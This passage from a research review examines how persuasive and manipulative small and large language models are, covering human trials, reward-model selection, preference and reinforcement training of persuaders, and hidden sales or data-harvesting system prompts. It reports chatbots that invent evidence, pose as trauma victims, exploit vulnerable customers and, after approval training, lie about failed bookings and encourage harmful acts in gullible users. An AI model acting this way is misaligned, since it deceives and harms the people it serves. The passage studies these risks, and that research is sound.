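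However, the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt changes many things at once. Their figures suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have added about 5 points, but it added 2.8. Either each further claim adds less, or some claims persuade more than others. The results for the norms prompt support the second explanation, and suggest that claims about how many others support a policy persuade less than claims about what the policy would do. That prompt nearly tripled the number of claims in the same experiment, but persuaded people slightly less than the basic prompt did.

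The number of claims explains even less of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at the same rate would account for about 0.35 points, or a seventh of its total effect of 2.3 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as choosing claims that answered what the person had just said.

### The cost in accuracy

If chatbots persuade by supplying facts, it matters whether the facts are true. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The model scored 81 percent of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from GPT-4o, so nobody has checked the ratings this way for small models, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

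Among the uniformly trained models, larger ones were more accurate. In the second experiment, 71 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's claims passed the accuracy check, against 77 percent for the 405-billion-parameter version. Size did not guarantee accuracy, though, since only 70 percent of claims from GPT-4.5 (2025) passed.

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Under the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 73 to 45 percent for xAI's Grok-3 (2025). The reward model lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points. The fine-tuning conversations came largely from stronger models, and the Llama models may have learned from them to be more accurate. On these averages, using both methods would have added the reward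 model's persuasiveness and left claims slightly more accurate than at the start. The trade-off therefore depends on the method, and a developer who measures both persuasion and accuracy can sometimes avoid it.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of producing many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Its effect on opinion was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the instruction to lie barely changed how much the model lied. However, conditions with more false claims also persuaded no better once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The result may also depend on the subject. Ordinary political positions have true arguments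 on both sides, whereas Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories lost much of its effect when told to stay accurate.

### Knowing the person

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added an average of 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, although public worry about political persuasion has often centred on personal data, especially after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook profiles to target voters. They tested three ways of tailoring the conversation: putting the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included such information, and giving it to the reward model. The last two methods also used details such as age, gender, education, party and trust in AI.

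Personalisation helped most, by about 0.9 points, when the open models used a personalised reward model. This fits the idea that personal details help more in choosing among arguments than in writing them. The gain was still less than half of what the information prompt achieved without any data about the user. A chatbot also learns a lot about someone's reasons over seven turns of conversation, which leaves less for a profile to add.

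Finally, the researchers estimated the combined effect of these techniques. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive, and then measured the effect in those conversations. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed (26.5 in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues). The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, against 16 percent in the average condition. Because the selection could include frontier models such as GPT-4.5, this is an estimate of what a well-equipped campaign could have achieved in 2025. Someone with only an 8-billion-parameter model should expect a smaller effect.

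### When supervised fine-tuning did help

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for training. The French team started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been modified not to refuse requests and then trained to write like conspiracist websites. They trained it further in two stages on data from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study, which paired claims with arguments for them and recorded how much readers agreed with each claim before and after reading the argument.

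The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to produce an argument when given a claim. The second was preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of arguments for the same claim, a winner y₊ that had moved readers further and a loser y₋. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π₀:

h = log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)]

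The quantity h measures how much more the model favours the winner over the loser than it did before training. The variant used here, identity preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to minimise (h − 1/(2τ))², which brings h close to the fixed target 1/(2τ). The constant τ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Unlike best-of-k selection, this method changes the model itself, so it needs no judge after training.

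The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read ten short texts on issues such as statehood for Puerto Rico or the future of the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each one. One group read neutral texts. The other four read arguments that GPT-4 (2023) or the small model at one of its three stages had tailored to each reader's profile.

| Texts from | Average change in agreement |
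|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Small model before persuasion training | 0.103 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the change by 0.30 standard deviations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Preference optimisation added 0.03, but with about 175 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way, so a modest benefit remains possible. Dalmiere and colleagues say they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent.

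The effect of 0.30 is standardised by the spread of people's average changes over ten topics, which is much narrower than the spread of their opinions. It therefore cannot be compared with effects that other studies standardised by the spread of opinions, and it does not mean that fine-tuning here had a larger effect than the reward model in the British experiments.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because their models started at different levels of ability. Hackenburg and colleagues' small model could already hold a sensible conversation, so fine-tuning added little. The French model initially wrote like a conspiracist website, so training on well-made arguments taught it the task itself. This matches the static-message study, in which most of the larger models' advantage disappeared once the analysis adjusted for whether models did the task competently.

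The format and the data also differed. The French model was trained and tested on single arguments, while the British one had to learn from whole conversations, in which any one reply is only loosely connected to the final opinion. In the second stage, the French preference pairs came from the same small collection as the fine-tuning examples and may have held little new information, whereas the British reward model learned from 56,283 conversations and scored new replies as the model produced them. The failure of preference optimisation on a small dataset is therefore not evidence against using a well-trained reward model to select replies. Dalmiere and colleagues' result only partly agrees with the finding that training matters more than size, though they present it as agreeing, because the training that mattered in the British experiments was that of the reward model, and supervised fine-tuning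 alone made no clear difference.

The French study calls for caution, partly because the team did not preregister it (publish their analysis plan in advance). GPT-4's tailored arguments did no better than neutral text, although GPT models have moved opinion in many other experiments, so the GPT-4 texts may not fairly represent what the model can do. A supplementary analysis also fits the averages badly. It estimates that GPT-4 scores 0.127 above neutral text for someone with a typical starting opinion, but the group averages are almost identical. The comparison before and after supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem and deserves the most weight. Fine-tuning helped most among people who initially agreed least, and hardly at all among those who already agreed.

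### Reinforcement learning on simulated audiences

In reinforcement learning, unlike preference optimisation, the model learns from scores on replies it writes itself. It can find approaches that appear in no dataset, and after training it runs without a judge. But it needs far more scored conversations than researchers can feasibly hold with people.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trains a persuader with 3 billion parameters, using language models as the audience. The persuader first lists objections the listener might have, and a small classifier estimates where the listener currently stands on each. The persuader then uses those estimates to argue its case, and training rewards it for shifting the listener's stated agreement. The trained model outperformed much larger ones, including GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4 percent across several simulated listeners and sets of topics.

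Smaller models have still scored well on persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues describe work by Mishra and colleagues (2022) on systems of at most 500 million parameters that asked for donations. The reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition, and a version that added emotion to the finished replies reached a donation rate of 67 percent. Because the reward combined five goals, the rate doesn't show which of them made the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a method by Singh and colleagues (2024) that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs with the same author and similar content but very different numbers of likes. A larger model wrote explanations of why one tweet had done better, and a small model trained on these explanations surpassed GPT-4 at making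 text more persuasive. However, likes measure popularity among people who chose to follow the account, and a popular tweet may not have changed anyone's mind.

Simulated listeners are a weaker substitute for people than likes are. A language model playing a sceptic may give way to a confident tone or a restatement of its own words, and a persuader in training will learn to exploit such weaknesses because they are the easiest source of reward. In more than 40 percent of cases, the models that Chen and colleagues tested misjudged which of two replies had changed a real person's view. A persuader trained on such listeners could become very good at convincing language models without getting better at convincing people. The *ToMAP* result shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn to pursue a persuasive goal effectively. Finding out whether that skill carries over to people would require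 testing the trained model on them, alongside an untrained copy and a control group.

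## How well the claimed parity with frontier models holds up

The first premise is that adapted small models influence people about as much as frontier models. For persuasion, this premise rests largely on one result, in which Llama-3.1-8B (2024) matched GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. But the comparison was with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

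### Which frontier model, at which date

In their third experiment, which tested only closed models, Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects of 11.8 points for the March version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, all from 2025. The small model scored 9.0 points in the second experiment. Comparing these results is reasonable because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was tested in both experiments and scored almost the same each time. The small model about matched Grok-3, which used roughly 600 times as much training compute, and came within 2 points of GPT-4.5. It fell 2.8 points short of the newer GPT-4o, so if a gap of more than 2 points refutes the premise, the premise was already false for the best model of spring 2025.

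OpenAI's later training most likely produced the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. That doesn't help a small deployer much, since OpenAI has not published what it did.

### Frontier models against human experts

Later frontier models have out-persuaded human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Participants exchanged messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI was one of six models, from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (2026). The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

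In the first three experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy positions, and every model was given the information prompt that had worked best in the 19-model study. Across the first two, the models moved people by an average of 13.9 points. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. The team then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but their effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, had an effect 5.9 points smaller than the AI's.

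In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the models can deliver. The models wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to about 55 words and a 92-second wait, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate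 claims accounted for 75 percent. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no clear difference.

That last analysis shows only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made. The experiment with the slowed-down models is stronger evidence, but it changed message length and speed together. Long, fast messages may also work by leaving people less time to think of objections.

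### Whether small models share the advantage

An 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card can write a few hundred words in seconds, so it has much the same speed advantage over a human typist as a frontier model. Its lower accuracy may not make it much less persuasive. Participants in the expert study could hardly tell when a partner was misinforming them. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

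Frontier models also write quickly, and they seem to fit more relevant claims into what they write. In the 19-model study, the information prompt raised the number of claims most in the models that were already the most persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. A small model can produce equally long messages, but it may run out of relevant points sooner and start repeating itself. Persuasion also depends on more than the number of claims, since the reward model's gain came with only about one extra claim per conversation.

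The small model averaged 9.0 points over eight prompts, and the information prompt did about 2 points better than the average of those eight. Adding 2 points gives a rough estimate of 11.0, about 3 points below the 13.9 that frontier models achieved with the same prompt. The coached debaters scored about 10. On this estimate, a small model with a good judge trails current frontier models but is already about as persuasive as a coached champion, which is worrying for anyone concerned about its influence. However, the issues and participants differed between the studies, and the extra 2 points are uncertain. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same information prompt on four models and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1 (2025), the prompt reduced the shift in the share of people taking the chatbot's side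 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a small adapted model or a current frontier model. There appears to be no such experiment from 2026. Dalmiere and colleagues came closest, but they used GPT-4 (2023) for comparison, and their participants read single texts. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven frontier models from 2025, but no small models, on 19,145 people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 (both 2025), but each has far more than 15 billion parameters.

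In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues compared an open-weight model with a closed frontier model from 2026. In a single conversation about universal basic income, DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) by 0.82. Both estimates are imprecise. DeepSeek V3.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters, so if it is less persuasive than the frontier model, a small model that hasn't been adapted is probably even less persuasive. The experiment doesn't show how much adaptation would narrow the gap.

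### Whether a small judge would do

Only part of the system that matched GPT-4o was small, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o chose each reply. Anyone who copied this set-up would send every conversation through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could log the conversations or close the account. Concern about small models depends largely on their running without this oversight.

A less accurate judge would still help. The expected gain from choosing among candidates is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the replies' true persuasiveness. The GPT-4o judge added 3.0 points to a base of 5.9. A small judge with half its ρ would add 1.5, for a total of 7.4, about a point below the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. To come within 2 points of that model's 8.5, the small model needs a gain of only 0.6 points, a fifth of what the GPT-4o judge added. The 2-point margin is wide enough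 that matching the older GPT-4o doesn't depend much on the judge's quality, though keeping up with Grok-3 or GPT-4.5 does.

No one appears to have tested a small judge of persuasiveness on people. Chai's companion app shows that a tiny reward model can learn from real users, but that model learned to predict engagement, using the many immediate reactions the app collected. Data on changes in belief are much harder to collect, because people have to rate their views before and after each conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts, in part because transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models. A hostile deployer may find it harder to get the data than to run the judge.

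Small judges have worked in simulation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained Qwen3-4B (2025) to persuade Qwen3-14B, which played people with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threatened identity or a dislike of being pushed. After each exchange, a temporary copy of the listener answered three yes-or-no questions, among them whether it was now more open to the proposal. The answer to question k at turn t gives a score

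sₖ(t) = P(yes) − P(no)

which runs from −1 to 1. The average of the three scores, B(t), serves as a measure of belief, and the persuader's reward for the turn is

r(t) = (B(t) − B(t − 1)) / 2

If the average rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the persuader earns 0.3. Because the formula rewards change, the persuader gains nothing from a listener who was favourable all along. These rewards also show which replies helped, which a single reward at the end of the conversation would not. The persuader also earned 3 points for full acceptance and 1 for conditional acceptance, and lost 1 if the listener reached no decision and 3 if it refused. A second copy of Qwen3-14B judged the whole conversation and gave a further score.

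After training, the 4-billion-parameter model won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios. Five models without this training, including GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), reached at most 25.8 percent. No model used in the training had more than 14 billion parameters. However, outright refusals were about equally rare for every model, at 4 to 11 percent. The models differed mainly in how many conversations ended without a decision. Training may have taught the small model mainly to press for an answer, which its reward encouraged and which the other models had less reason to do.

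### When the listener is also a model

Claims that small models match or beat large ones at persuasion often come from tests in which a language model plays the listener. Some of those results reflect how easily a particular listener is persuaded. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two models only for changing the belief of a simulated stubborn listener. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the listener's belief by 0.49 on average, and the larger Qwen3-8B shifted it by 0.37. After training, both reached 0.86.

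The tactics the small models used to reach this result might not work on people. On one set of test cases, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. The models also began using phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", which would be odd to write to a person but makes sense when the reader is a program that has to report a belief.

A persuasion score can depend as much on the listener as on the persuader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, trained models to resist persuasion and cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62 percent. Chen and colleagues found that every language model they tested became harder to persuade when asked to judge Reddit arguments as an observer instead of playing the person addressed. These models also gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals, and more to signs of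 credibility and to formatting. A persuader that did well with such a listener might only have learned to write neat, authoritative-looking text.

Without training for these tests, the smallest models scored near the bottom on most of the nine that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared. The exceptions come largely from refusals by larger models. In one test, models had to argue for a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) corrected the falsehood in 64 percent of its paragraphs, and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) declined in some way 84 percent of the time. Both lost points for this. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, against a median of 63 percent for all the models. A small model can therefore match a frontier model's score on a manipulative task by being willing to do it, so similar scores are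 not evidence of equal skill. Willingness may still be what matters to someone choosing a tool for propaganda.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Nearly all the human experiments paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot, which bears on the second premise, that the effect matters in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues instead gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a general-purpose assistant to use for their own purposes. After four weeks of getting used to it, some voters spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic was relevant to the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

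Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On the question the researchers treated as a ballot, the covert version shifted 1 percent of votes, which could be due to chance.

Opportunities were scarce. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects to jobs, money and AI, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the treated group never encountered it. Scarcity doesn't explain everything, though. Being in the treated group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

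0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention gives the chatbot little room to argue, and the sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, versus 212 in the open one.

Treated participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. A firm that pushed users harder would probably change more minds but lose more customers. Users' suspicion is a limited safeguard, though, because treated participants sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment.

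The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about small models. But the main obstacle to persuasion was that few conversations offered an opening for it, and that would be the same for a model of any size. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, which told the assistant to be discreet. A model trained to persuade, or one that drew on slanted sources, might have been more persuasive. However, they picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

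### Whether scarce attention is enough protection

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading someone is the easy part and that getting their attention is hard. Figures from Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, are consistent with this. In one week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

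Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. This saving of a quarter to a half suggests that AI doesn't make persuasion so cheap that low success rates stop mattering, as some might argue. If reaching people makes up most of the remaining cost, replacing a frontier model with a small one would hardly change the total. The argument is stronger for a firm that already has an audience, such as the maker of a popular companion app.

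Repeated contact might also make up for weak individual conversations. In the field experiment, the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Even so, they had fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, which is a poor test of an app that someone talks to every night. Persuasive effects also fade over time. In the expert study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. It is unknown whether frequent conversations could outpace that decline.

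The sceptics have the most trouble ruling out small groups of susceptible people, because averages can hide them. If 2 percent of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. That is roughly the size of the standard error in the field experiment, so the effect could easily go unnoticed. Participants who already trusted the assistant showed a larger effect than the rest, 0.060 against 0.021, but the difference could be chance. The experiment was too small to confirm or exclude susceptible groups.

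Attention is also less scarce in places where people go to argue. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users, partly by lying about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch still rates current AI persuasion overall as between that of a typical person and a typical professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. That inference is fair for large effects but weaker for covert ones, which their operators try to hide.

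### Propagandists who host their own models

Some influence operations already run open-weight models themselves. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was generating articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines instead of using Western AI companies. The network had set up at least 200 new sites since March. Because the operators hosted the model themselves, no AI company could read their prompts or shut down their account.

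An operation of this kind has little need for a frontier model because it publishes single texts, where most of the advantage of larger models disappeared once a model could write coherently and stay on topic. It also doesn't need the live judge or the long conversations behind the small model's 9 points.

The number of sites measures CopyCop's output, but it is a poor guide to how many people read the articles, let alone believed them. The network competes for limited attention like everyone else, and being able to produce text easily doesn't help it win readers unless influencers or real news outlets pass the stories on. Measuring its effect on opinion would require readership data and a comparable group of people who never saw the stories.

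## Manipulation: on instruction, and learned from users' approval

A chatbot may manipulate people because its deployer told it to, usually in a system prompt, or because its training rewarded manipulation that nobody asked for. An auditor who obtains the system prompt can read the instruction, but manipulation learned in training involves no written instruction, and the deployer may not know about it.

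### Chatbots built to draw out personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate manipulation in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a randomised trial with 502 people. They combined four system prompts with three open-weight models, Mistral-7B (2023), Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B (both 2024), to make 12 chatbots. Each participant talked to one chatbot about any topic they liked, and found out only afterwards that the study was about personal information.

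The benign prompt asked only for a conversation. The direct prompt told the chatbot to ask openly for personal details in every reply. With the user-benefit prompt, the chatbot dealt with the person's request first and then asked for personal details. The reciprocal prompt added sympathy, stories about other people's experiences and promises of confidentiality. A language model then counted the details each person disclosed, in 103 categories ranging from names to credit card numbers. Its coding agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations (0.82, where 1 is perfect).

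| Prompt | Personal details disclosed | Participants found to have given false details |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign | 4 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 |

The last column comes from a check on 70 people who admitted giving false details. The researchers could compare 41 of them with the recruitment company's records, and 40 of those 41 had given false details.

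People disclosed more to the other chatbots than to the benign ones mainly because they were asked more. In 85 percent of their conversations, the benign chatbots rarely asked for anything personal. Comparing the direct and reciprocal prompts is more useful for studying manipulation, because those chatbots asked about equally often. The reciprocal chatbots, which offered sympathy, drew out fewer details, but people rarely lied to them and trusted them about as much as the benign ones. A firm that wants accurate records might well prefer this manipulative version. With the direct prompt, people showed discomfort in a third of conversations, and one wrote that they felt "like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal prompt, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

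Llama-3-70B obtained significantly more personal information than Llama-3-8B (p = 0.04) or Mistral-7B (p = 0.0005), and the two small models did not differ clearly. Mistral-7B tended to stop asking for personal information after two or three exchanges and just answer questions. Llama-3-8B kept asking, but Llama-3-70B often asked several questions in one message and gave livelier, more specific replies. People noticed that Llama-3-70B asked for too much, yet they rated its privacy risk and trustworthiness no differently.

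This counts against the premise that small models match larger ones, at least for this kind of manipulation. The trial's Llama-3-70B is a mid-sized model, and no frontier model was included, so the gap between small and frontier models could be wider. Zhan and colleagues compared their models' replies with those of GPT-4o (2024) on invented prompts and found them similar, but similar wording need not have a similar effect on people. Still, the small models worked, and building each chatbot took only a system prompt.

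The researchers also gave 50 more people an ordinary web form and told them their answers would personalise a chatbot. Only 24 percent filled in anything. Of the people who talked to the 70-billion-parameter model, 97.5 percent disclosed something with the user-benefit prompt and 93 percent with the reciprocal prompt. The comparison favours the chatbots, since one passing remark about a hobby counted as disclosure and the form group took part separately. Participants may also have trusted all the chatbots more than usual because a university ran the study.

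### Hidden sales goals

Hidden instructions can be used to sell as well as to draw out information. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers recorded which option each model recommended by default, then wrote a system prompt telling it to promote the other one. Some customers mentioned a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and matched customers said the opposite.

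A pushy assistant might bring up a customer's circumstances whatever they are, so the researchers measured how much more it exploited the vulnerable ones. If e is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the promoted option, then

τ = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable) − (e with goal − e without goal, matched)

Suppose a sales goal raises e from 2 to 20 percent for customers short of money and from 2 to 10 percent for other customers. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so τ is 10 percentage points.

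Nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters pushed the promoted option in 54.1 percent of replies, up from 13.9 percent without the goal. Their τ was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. They did not single out customers who said they had nobody to talk to, and they targeted customers who knew little about the subject less often than those who knew it well. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash (2026) had a higher τ than the open models, at 21.6 points for money worries and 19.4 for distress. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol (2026) hardly ever pushed the option.

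Whether a model will manipulate people therefore seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size. GPT-6.1-sol's restraint protects only the customers of firms that use it. A firm that wants a more compliant assistant can switch to another model or fine-tune an open-weight one.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not its effect on people. For that, they cite a trial by Sabour and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, though they still rated the advisers as helpful. If one person in five would have chosen that option anyway (odds of 1 to 4), a fivefold rise in the odds means that 56 percent would choose it. Jiang and colleagues report no comparable figure for a small model.

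### One round of training on approval

A deployer who never asks for manipulation can still get it by training a chatbot on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B, which already had its developer's safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Irvine and colleagues had trained reward models on real companion-app users, but here language models played the users. One round works like this:

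1. The current chatbot holds a batch of conversations, typically 160 per environment. Each begins with a different situation, for example someone who wants theatre tickets for their parents' anniversary.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. Its score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it puts 50 percent on a 6, 30 percent on a 7 and 20 percent on an 8, the score is 6.7. For longer conversations, the researchers average the scores over the replies.
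3. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, which makes ten of each out of 160. The researchers discard the rest.
4. Training makes the approved replies more probable and the disapproved ones less so.
5. The updated chatbot meets a new batch of users, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

The fourth step uses a method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. For each reply y, it compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy, π₀:

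h = log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Training raises σ(β(h − z)) for approved replies and σ(β(z − h)) for disapproved ones. z estimates how far the model has drifted from the copy on average, β sets how strongly the drift counts, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that flattens out so that no single reply dominates. This method doesn't need two replies to the same message, unlike the preference optimisation in the French persuasion study, so it suits an app with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

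Suppose the ticket-booking tool fails. In the first batch, most replies admit the error and get low ratings. A few happen to be vague about it and score better, so they are among the ten approved conversations. The next version of the chatbot is vague more often, and one of its replies may say that the tickets are booked. The simulated user can't see the error and rates that reply highly, so the next round of training makes such lies more common.

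### What the chatbot learned

The researchers built four settings in which approval and good behaviour could come apart.

| Setting | What the simulated user approves of | What Llama-3-8B learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | A booking that seems to be going well | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
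| Advice on a risky choice | Good experiences after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users take it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Some of it carried over between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on risky choices also lied about bookings. Google's Gemma-2 (2024) developed similar problems at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama-3-8B or to the smallest models.

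Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, the chatbot wrote that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. This reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because the prompt had pressed the model very hard to state its motives and such text doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrived at its answer. The training incentive explains the behaviour without any need to assume intent.

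### Singling out 2 percent of users

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is least plausible for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Each conversation began with notes on the user, like the memory of a companion app. Users described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot approved of harmful encouragement, while those described as independent disapproved of it.

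Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. When the researchers gave it the same person twice, changing only the character traits in the notes, it advised one version responsibly and encouraged harmful behaviour in the other.

A little probability shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose a harmful reply gains g points of approval from an exploitable user and loses l from anyone else. It pays off on average when the probability p that the user is exploitable satisfies

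p × g > (1 − p) × l

If g and l are equal, p has to exceed one half, so a chatbot that knew nothing about its users would do best to behave. Now suppose that 90 percent of exploitable users mention relying heavily on the chatbot, but only 1 percent of other users do. Among people who mention it, the exploitable share is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

For those users, harmful encouragement is now the higher-scoring choice, even though they make up under 3 percent of the total.

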